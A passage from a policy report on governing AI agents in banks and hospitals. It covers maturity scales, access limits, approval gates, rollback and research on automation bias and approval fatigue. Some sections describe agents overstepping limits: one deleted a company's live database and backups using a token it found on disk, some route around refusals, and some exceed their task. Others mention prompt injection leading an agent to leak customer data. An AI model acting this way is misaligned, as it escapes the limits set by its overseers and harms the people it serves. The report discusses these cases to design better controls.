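Suppose a hospital has 40 agents, all in its inventory and with named owners. It logs 97% of their tool calls, limits 96% of workflows to the minimum patient data and typically revokes a retired agent's credentials within a day. One agent is outside its approved configuration, and the hospital has had one incident in two months. It has a stop button for its agents but has never tried it.

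This hospital is at Level 4, the highest level, under the healthcare thresholds. Prakash and colleagues include a kill switch in their recommended architecture, but none of the seven measures requires testing it. The closest measure is the time taken to revoke credentials. A median of one day is fast enough for retiring an agent but too slow for stopping one that is sending patients the wrong discharge instructions.

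CASE places the hospital lower. Every layer's list includes some way of stopping or isolating agents, so without drills no layer can reach the 0.75 band. If all four layers score 0.50, the index is 0.50 and the hospital just reaches L2. If the hospital also has no controls on how its agents affect one another, the layer covering those interactions scores zero, the index falls to 0.15 and the hospital is at L0, the bottom of this scale, even though it is at the top of the other.

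The lower grade is the more useful warning for a hospital that wants agents to act alone. Telukunta and colleagues report, from experience running such platforms rather than from measurement, that overrides, rollback and circuit breakers stayed useful only when people tested them on a schedule. Hospitals test backup generators for much the same reason.

If the hospital had the inventory and little else, it would score low on both models. In Prakash and colleagues' simulation, hospitals with only a registry never reached Level 2. An inventory alone would probably earn nothing in CASE, which requires at least a quarter of a layer's mechanisms for the first 0.25.

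*AGL-1* (2026) separately assesses whether a firm knows which agents exist and whether it can limit, interrupt, escalate and audit them, instead of giving a single grade. This would at least show the hospital's board where the problem lies. But the strong answer on control consists of separate identities, tool limits, approval gates, transaction boundaries and traces of actions, and again does not include a successful test of the stop button.

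### Evidence on validity

A maturity level is of little use unless different assessors would assign the same level and firms at higher levels have fewer or less serious failures. There is hardly any evidence on whether either condition holds.

Prakash and colleagues tested their model by simulating six months at hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds under four arrangements: no governance, a registry only, a light version of the NIST framework, and their own full framework. They ran each combination 1,000 times, with random events such as an owner leaving or an agent accessing too much patient data. Only hospitals with the full framework reached Level 2, in 18.5% to 21.1% of runs.

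The paper presents this as evidence that the levels distinguish good governance from bad. But it also assumes detection rates of 78% to 92% for its own framework and 25% to 50% for the NIST version, so the simulation mostly shows that these assumptions and the thresholds fit together. It does show how demanding Level 2 is. After six months, the medium-sized hospital with the full framework still averaged 0.12 incidents per agent per month, above the limit of 0.10.

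Telukunta and colleagues applied CASE to 35 enterprise deployments from the outside, using case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements, and counted anything undocumented as absent. All 35 came out at L0, with indexes between 0 and 0.125, and 28 had identical scores. Companies rarely publish their kill-switch drills, so the scores probably reflect disclosure as much as maturity. The researchers accept that the scores are lower bounds. They doubt that disclosure explains why every deployment scored zero for interacting agents, because none of the 22 commercial and open-source tools they examined fully covers that layer, though a firm could still have built its own. Because every deployment was at L0, the study can't show whether firms at L3 do better.

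Telukunta and colleagues' study of 62 agent failures gives some support to the emphasis on weak spots, since 82% involved more than one layer. The layer for interacting agents was the weakest, or tied for weakest, in all 35 deployments, so a firm following the index would invest there first. Yet that layer played a part in only 27% of the failures, against 69% to 85% for each of the others. Telukunta and colleagues reply that few firms run large groups of agents yet, and that this kind of failure will become more common as more do. That may well be right, but a bank with two unconnected agents has more urgent problems to fix.

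Naik and colleagues found that none of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents that they reviewed reports how consistently people assign its levels. Their search was broad but not exhaustive, and it did not list the healthcare model or CASE, but neither of these provides that evidence. The healthcare simulation had no assessors. The agreement statistics for CASE (0.83 between two prompts to one AI model, and 0.64 between models from different companies, where 1 is perfect) measure how consistently the models classified incidents, not how consistently anyone graded a firm. *The Authority Resolution Framework* describes its scale as a practical tool without empirical validation, and the same is true of the field as a whole.

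### Grading one release by its evidence

AgentStripes grades a single released version of an agent rather than an organisation. It covers 40 capabilities, such as limits on how long a run can last and approval before consequential actions. Assessors rate each capability from 0 to 3 and separately record how strong the evidence is. The credit for evidence is 0.50 for documentation, 0.70 for code, 0.85 for the developer's own test runs, 0.95 for a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and 1 for tests by the assessor or an independent party.

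The score for a capability is its rating divided by three, multiplied by the credit. An adequate approval gate (rated 2) that assessors can see in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70, or about 0.47. A strong one (rated 3) that exists only in the documentation scores 0.50. It seems wrong for a description to score higher than working code, and Naik and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The weighted score converts into a rating of 0 to 7 stripes, but a release can't get more than two unless actual runs demonstrate its main safety behaviours. For the approval gate, testers must try every consequential tool, including with malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads, and repeat each scenario at least five times. If the agent acts even once without approval, the demonstration fails. A seven-stripe rating requires independent testing. An emergency stop is optional at every level and counts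 only if it raises the score, so a hospital could buy a highly rated agent without knowing whether it could halt the agent.

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agent repositories, with language models as judges. They used only code and documentation, so no repository could get more than two stripes. Seventeen repositories got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen the necessary files.

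When a second panel of judges saw the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a comparison where the panel and usually the selection of files had changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same, which is no better than chance. This suggests that two careful assessors who receive different documents from the same firm may well assign it different levels. The levels also depend heavily on the thresholds, as lowering one safety requirement from "adequate" to "basic" changed 13 of the 30.

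This is more than the developers of the organisational models have published about them, but it is still an early test. The judges came from one family of AI models, no human checked their ratings, and the rules were revised after results were seen. No evidence yet links more stripes to fewer failures. A good result also would not show whether the firm using the agent has anyone to answer the agent's requests for approval.

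### Self-assessment, vendors and averages

Organisations that grade themselves have a reason to be generous, particularly if the grade goes to a board or an examiner. The best argument for self-assessment is that insiders know where the gaps are, while an outsider may see only the documents prepared for the visit. To limit generous scoring while still using insiders' knowledge, CASE has two assessors score independently and counts an undocumented capability as absent. This works better if one assessor, perhaps from internal audit, doesn't report to the person who runs the agents.

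Commercial motives can shape a maturity scale. Telukunta and colleagues describe Microsoft's model as running from experimentation to "agent-first operation", and a company that sells agents has a reason to put heavy use of them at the top. Naik and colleagues work at Algen.AI and have also published a governance platform for AI systems, though they declare no competing interests. Vendor models can still be useful, because vendors see many deployments and learn what fails. Buyers can also check the reasoning behind a model when its criteria are published, as with AgentStripes, whose capability definitions and scoring code are public. A bank can drop any criterion that rewards buying more agents.

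Firm-wide averages can hide the agents that matter most. A hospital group with 200 agents meets the 99% ownership threshold with two agents unowned, and one of those could be drafting drug doses. Medians can also hide long delays. If a hospital revokes 51 of 100 sets of credentials within an hour and leaves the other 49 active for a year, its median revocation time is still under an hour. The CASE index guards against averaging between layers, but it can't reveal a badly run department inside a well-run bank. A firm-wide grade is useful because boards need an overall view and departments often share identity and logging systems, but it shouldn't be used to decide what a particular agent may do.

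### Low, medium and high maturity

Three bands are enough for governance maturity, as they are for autonomy, provided the organisation grades each area where it uses agents (such as card disputes or discharge planning) and bases each grade on the weakest control that area depends on.

| Maturity | What the organisation can show | Healthcare model | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Controls exist only in policy, or cover some agents without anyone measuring the gaps | 1, and 2 if critical agents are among the gaps | L0, L1 |
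| Medium | Controls run on every critical agent, and the organisation measures coverage and tracks the gaps | Otherwise 2 and 3, and 4 without a tested stop | L2 |
| High | Controls run on every agent, people test stopping and fallback at least yearly, and the organisation reassesses after major changes | 4 with those tests | L3, L4 |

These bands are judgements, no better validated than the scales they borrow from, and the matches between scales are approximate, but someone can check them by asking for a few specific records. The hospital with 40 agents has medium maturity at best, and a successful drill of its stop button and fallback would remove the most obvious obstacle to a higher grade. The bank that leaves its alerts unread on Sundays has low maturity for any agent that works on Sundays and depends on those alerts, however good its records are for the rest of the week.

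## Controls for agents that only read, draft or recommend

A bank with low governance maturity might keep its dispute agent at low autonomy. The agent reads each case and recommends whether to refund the customer, and a clerk decides and issues any refund. The clerk's review is the main control, so safety depends on how well she catches the agent's mistakes. Low autonomy therefore does not mean low risk. Mistakes by the hospital's dosing agent, for example, reach patients if the pharmacist misses them.

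A person's click does not always count as a review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) gives the example of a hiring manager who rejects a candidate based on a low automated score. The ICO says this can be a decision without meaningful human involvement. Such decisions require extra legal safeguards.

### Limits on access

Read-only access means the agent's credentials don't let it change anything, so the card system will refuse any refund the agent tries to issue. The bank has to check the agent's tools as well as its databases, because an agent that can search the web or send email can leak data without changing any records.

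Retrieval limits determine which records the agent can read. A strict limit ties access to the case, so the agent can read a customer's card transactions and past disputes only while that customer's dispute is open. Without such a limit, an instruction planted in a shop's reply could lead the agent to look up other customers and put their details in its draft. But if the limit is so tight that the agent can't see the customer's letter about her stolen wallet, it may recommend refusing a valid claim.

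The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)'s *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions and the checklist is a self-assessment aid, so it does not bind banks or hospitals.

### Sources, labels and records

Source display shows the evidence for a recommendation alongside it. If the agent recommends refusing a refund because the customer has bought from the shop before, the clerk should be able to open the records of those purchases with one click. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should fetch the records from the card system, because a model can misquote them. Even then, the clerk sees only the evidence the agent used, so a police report that the agent missed would not appear.

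A label marks text as an AI draft until a person approves it. Without one, a nurse may mistake a draft summary for a colleague's note. Labels do not ensure careful review, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Rejecting advice should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

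With sampling, a second person rechecks some cases after the clerk has decided them. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives 10% as an example rate and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. That matters for refunds, because customers who wrongly receive one rarely complain. The paper cautions that sampling happens after the harm and can miss errors in the unsampled cases. It suggests checking a larger share of high-risk and low-confidence cases.

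Finally, the bank records whether the clerk accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation. This record is cheap to keep but surprisingly hard to interpret.

### The errors that get past a reviewer

Suppose the agent advises on 10,000 disputes and is wrong in 5% of them, or 500 cases. A clerk who catches 80% of the errors misses 100, while one who catches only 50% misses 250.

| Agent's errors | Share caught | Errors that pass | Advice accepted |
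|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 100 | 96% |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 97.5% |
| 250 | 50% | 125 | 98.75% |

In the last row, the bank's new agent makes half as many errors, but more errors reach customers than in the first row because the clerk has become less attentive. This could well happen. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

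The last column assumes that the clerk never changes correct advice. Her acceptance rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points when her catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, so a manager could easily miss the change. A perfect reviewer would still accept 95% of the advice. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A rate that high is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the officers' review was careless.

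The record is more useful once the firm knows the right answers. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its recommendation in 79.2% of those. The diagnoses they switched to were correct 95.9% of the time. When they rejected the AI's advice, their final diagnosis was correct only 31.7% of the time. Without these accuracy figures, the high acceptance rate could be mistaken for automation bias.

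A reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them. If the bank's clerk overturned 1% of the agent's 9,500 correct recommendations, she would create 95 errors, almost as many as she lets through in the first row.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Professionals in several experiments caught far fewer than 80% of the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital should tolerate,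 so these figures don't carry over directly to practice.

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The other three cases had no planted errors, so the drop in the affected cases was probably about twice the average gap.

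Omissions may be harder to catch than false alarms. In a small study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. Of the cancers the tool failed to flag, readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. When the tool flagged healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared more cases than they had without it. If the same holds for text, a patient summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy is more dangerous than one that invents an allergy.

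Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to try hard, and the effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. All four studies without the bias used experts on realistic tasks. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment with nearly 800 people in which wrong advice from a dermatology tool reduced laypeople's accuracy, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But the mammogram readers were also experts doing familiar work. Because the results vary so much, a firm should measure how often its own reviewers catch errors instead of relying on a figure from another study.

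A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't see some errors. EDPS describes an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). A loan officer can't tell from a single refusal that the agent refuses women more often, so the bank has to compare outcomes across groups of customers.

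### Measures against automation bias

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice is sensible, but trial results differ on how much it helps. In the dermatology experiment, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Those who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

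The AI in the second trial had no planted errors and scored 87% by itself, which makes these results easier to reconcile. Deferring to a good adviser usually improves decisions. Judging first matters more when the adviser is wrong, which that trial was not designed to test. The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat clinicians' answers when it had seen them. In a sample of cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% when the AI did. A firm that wants two independent opinions should have the agent record its answer before it sees the person's. Judging first makes little sense for drafting, because a clerk would have to write the letter before seeing the agent's draft.

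Explanations can mislead as well as help. In the dermatology experiment, they improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found a positive effect on clinicians' decisions in 23 of 34 studies. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm. A link to the original record seems better than a fluent explanation because the reviewer can use it to check the agent's claim, but these studies did not compare the two.

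Cues about when to doubt the AI's advice have somewhat better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received advice that was wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, since *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people tell good advice from bad, while charts of its past performance made them rely on it more even when it was wrong. Having the AI ask reflective questions also helped in that experiment.

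Seeding known errors tests reviewers and may keep them alert. Airports already do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and gives screeners feedback on their performance (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A bank could put 50 wrong recommendations in a clerk's queue over a few months, block any resulting payments, and tell her afterwards which errors she missed. If she caught 40, her measured detection rate would be 80%, though with only 50 tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%.

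*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that seeding improves detection. Students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays containing a T, with feedback, into 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Further experiments showed that the benefit depends on the seeded targets closely resembling the real ones. Practice at spotting wrong amounts may therefore do little to help a clerk spot a wrong name. Searching for letters is also very different from reviewing a recommendation, so the case for using seeding to measure detection is stronger than the case for using it to improve detection.

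### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, both to recognise bad advice and to take over when the agent is off. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that routine AI use may erode this ability. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to find polyps. Doctors found an adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, The Hospitalist reports. But the study was observational, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) said other factors might explain the fall.

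Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI use and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after it was removed their rate was not significantly higher than at the start.

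This weakens the case for skill loss but does not rule it out. The result for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of around five percentage points, close to the Polish result. Neither study involved agents that draft or recommend in words. Testing people periodically without the system, as EDPS recommends, is a reasonable precaution and would also show whether the fallback works.

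### What must be in place before use

Even the least mature organisation needs some controls before it uses an agent that only reads, drafts or recommends. EDPS doesn't rank its measures by urgency, so the order below is our judgement.

| Area | Before first use | Can usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An inventory entry and owner, read-only credentials, retrieval limits | Automatic masking of unneeded data |
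| Review | A qualified person with time and authority to reject advice, trained on examples of the agent's failures | Confidence signals, rotation of reviewers |
| Records | Labels, links to sources, a log of advice and decisions, a small manual sample | Formal sampling rates, routine seeded errors, outside audits |
| Fallback | A way to switch the agent off and staff who can do the work by hand | Scheduled tests of staff without the agent |

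The organisation also needs to test the agent on past cases with known answers, to learn how often it errs and therefore how much the reviewer must catch. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

How soon a control is needed depends on the harm a mistake could cause. A bank that uses an agent to summarise complaints can wait a year before planting errors in the summaries to test its reviewers. A hospital that uses an agent to draft doses should test whether its pharmacist catches wrong ones before the agent's first real draft, and have a second pharmacist check each change independently. If the hospital can't do either, it isn't ready for that agent, even at low autonomy.

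## Controls for agents that act with approval or within limits

At medium autonomy, the bank's dispute agent can credit a customer up to $200 on its own and needs a clerk's approval for anything larger. The small credits take effect before anyone checks them, so fixed limits have to contain the mistakes. For larger credits, the control depends on whether the clerk really judges each request.

### Permitted actions and limits

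Lists of allowed and denied actions can limit what an agent does. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software blocks any action on a deny list, lets through low-risk actions on an allow list, and sends everything else to a person. For the dispute agent, closing an account could be on the deny list and reading a transaction on the allow list. The deny list takes priority, so an overly broad allow rule can't permit a forbidden action.

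The bank should name specific actions where it can, because a model that sorts actions into categories will get some wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model classify 120 software tools from their descriptions. In a simulation, rules forbidding a whole category of action failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it.

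A limit of $200 per credit caps the loss from a single mistake, but not the total loss from repeated mistakes. The bank also needs a limit per case, so that the agent can't split a $900 credit into five of $180. It needs limits on total volume too. If the agent can issue at most 60 credits an hour, it can wrongly pay out up to $12,000 an hour, or $576,000 over an unmonitored weekend. A daily cap of $20,000 would reduce the weekend maximum to $40,000.

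The right limit may change with each job. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, where the human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer before each monthly run. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything above that maximum. Bain also recommends caps on an agent's running time, its computing costs and the number of tools it can use in a row.

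A trading error at Citigroup shows why a limit should block an action instead of only warning about it. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, but the other $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling. The Bank of England's notice says the order set off 711 alerts. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode in a pop-up that showed only 18 lines without scrolling.

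When Citigroup sold £1.1bn of equities by mistake, no hard block covered the order as a whole, according to the FCA, quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. A person made this mistake, but an agent could also enter a wrong amount. Guidance for agents only recommends value limits, but the fines show that a bank can pay heavily for weak limits in trading.

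### Approval gates and second approvers

An approval gate should let through only the exact request that a person approved. If nobody answers, the request should expire. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent tries something that no approval policy covers.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another route after a refusal. For example, if a clerk rejects a $900 credit, the agent might try a $200 credit, which needs no approval. The refusal should therefore block further credits on that case until a person reopens it.

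Two-person approval requires two people to agree before the agent acts. If each independently catches 60% of wrong requests, 16% get through, compared with 40% for one approver. The benefit shrinks if both read the same misleading summary, or if the second assumes the first has checked. The second approver should therefore not see the first one's decision. Two-person approval doubles the work of reviewing, so it makes most sense for rare actions with severe consequences, such as changing a hospital's standard doses.

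### Delays, dry runs and rollback

With delayed execution, the system accepts an action but waits before carrying it out, and anyone with the authority can cancel it in the meantime. A bank could hold the agent's letters for two hours. The delay only helps if somebody is likely to notice a mistake in time, and it is a poor choice where waiting does harm, as when a customer needs a stolen card blocked.

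An undo window also has to cover every route to the action. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent found an access token on disk and sent the deletion directly to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions sent through its API took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour window to both routes.

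In a dry run, software works out what an action would change without carrying it out. An approver might then see that a request to "correct duplicate credits" would affect 4,000 accounts instead of four. A dry run can become outdated if the accounts change before the agent acts, so the system should check again at execution and stop if the result differs.

Rollback restores the earlier state after an action has taken effect. The bank needs a record of each account's state before the action, stored where the agent can't alter it. The same call that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its volume-level backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Bain recommends automatic rollback when an agent breaches a set performance threshold, and doesn't count an untested rollback as a control.

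### Which actions need approval

Actions are good candidates for approval if they are irreversible, exceed a set value, affect a person's rights, or are unusual for the agent. For the dispute agent, these might include sending a final letter, issuing a $900 credit, rejecting a fraud claim, and suddenly requesting mortgage records. IMDA recommends similar checkpoints and would also let users add their own, such as approval for purchases above an amount they choose.

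The unusual cases are the hardest to define. IMDA suggests flagging an agent that chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median. A bank could similarly flag a credit that is large for that type of dispute, even if it is under $200. Too many flags would overwhelm the approvers, so the bank should test the rule on past cases first.

Irreversible actions may be few enough for a person to check all of them. In Anthropic's study of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 2,000 actions a day would include 16 irreversible ones. But software engineering made up nearly half of that sample, and the share of irreversible actions would be much higher for an agent that sends letters and payments.

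### What the approver must see

The approver needs to see the effect of the action: who receives how much, from which account, and whether anyone can undo it, and until when. The approver also needs the customer's original request and the evidence, because an action can be within the agent's permissions but outside the task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

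Many existing approval prompts show little about what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in live products show a single line of raw command, while the most informative displays, such as previews of changes, accompany file edits and whole plans.

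Plain-language explanations can help approvers understand what an agent is about to do. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands and their side effects before asking for approval. For a payment, though, the approver should see the amount and recipient from the request itself, not from the agent's explanation. IMDA also suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. This makes it harder to approve without thinking, but staff may start pasting in the same sentence every time.

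### Reviewer capacity

Suppose the bank's agents produce 2,000 approval requests a day and a proper review takes 90 seconds. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day, so the bank needs nine reviewers if each can work attentively for six hours. A single reviewer would have less than 11 seconds per request.

If people review only the riskiest 10% of requests, they have 200 to review, which takes five hours at a minute and a half each. The riskiest requests are probably harder, however, and at four and a half minutes each they would take 15 hours.

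Whether this is safe depends on how the requests are selected for review. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 requests are harmful, and reviewers catch 50% of the harmful requests they see when they review all 2,000 but 80% when they review only 200.

| What people review | Harmful requests reviewed | Caught | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 200, chosen by a good rule | 15 | 12 | 8 |
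| 200, chosen by a weak rule | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 200, chosen at random | 2 | 1.6 | 18.4 |

Selective review catches more harmful requests only if the share of them that the rule selects, multiplied by the reviewers' new catch rate, exceeds their old catch rate. Here the catch rate rises from 50% to 80%, so the rule must select more than 62.5% of the harmful requests (0.50 divided by 0.80).

The harm from the other 1,800 requests also has to be tolerable. The rule should send irreversible actions to a person whatever their score, and value limits and rollback should cover the rest. The score should use facts from the bank's own systems, because an agent that describes its own requests could make a dangerous one look routine.

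Finally, the bank has to check a random sample of the requests that skipped review. If it examines 1,000 and finds nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful requests could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about five a day. A clean sample of 50 would be too small to rule out a much higher rate.

The assumption that people catch more when they review less also needs testing. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, on average. Another group reviewed only ten actions, selected by an AI model. The ten included all seven, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. Fewer prompts didn't make these participants noticeably more careful, although cutting 18 prompts to ten is a much smaller change than cutting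 2,000 to 200.

### How people behave at approval gates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as what occurs when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model assesses each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

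The gap is too large to dismiss, despite three reasons for caution. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk who answers for her approvals. Those who reached 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic was also presenting the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for safe commands. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about one command. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns.

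People also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic's earlier study found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it run without approvals. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This works better for code, which a programmer can often restore, than for payments that leave the bank immediately.

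Reviewers may also relax over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, and an improvement would justify some of the change.

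Hospitals have a longer record with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Overriding a warning is similar to approving an agent's action, because in both cases one click lets a possibly harmful step go ahead. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49% to 96%. In their own study of 112 clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance was also lower when reminders were repeated for the same patient, but acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Firms should therefore reduce the number of approval requests and remove repeats before addressing how long a prompt has been in use.

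Many alert overrides are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners produced 49.8% of the alerts, so refining one rule could have prevented a large share of them.

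People may pay more attention to warnings that are more relevant. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts based on the patient's own genes. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so relevance isn't the only factor. There is less evidence for other remedies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that ranking alerts by severity and requiring reasons for overrides have proved feasible only in single-site studies.

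### Approvals or fixed limits

People who consider human approval essential can point out that nobody can write a rule for every mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing can't cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so people have to judge actions as they happen. For example, a value limit would allow a $180 credit to a customer who is plainly lying, but an attentive clerk might stop it.

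Mitchell and colleagues accept that current oversight works badly, and that prolonged use of AI can erode the skills that oversight requires. They blame the design of agents and workplaces, which requires people to pursue their own goals, follow a lot of technical detail and monitor the agent at the same time. Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of reviewers and training to recognise fatigue. On this view, the 13.6% catch rate is a reason to improve the gates rather than remove them.

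The opposing view is that frequent approvals become a formality, and do harm if they lead the firm to believe that someone has checked. A fixed limit works the same way on the thousandth request as on the first. At Citigroup, the trader could click past the soft blocks but not the hard ones. Limits can also remove the need for many approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains its mistakes, cut approval prompts by 84%.

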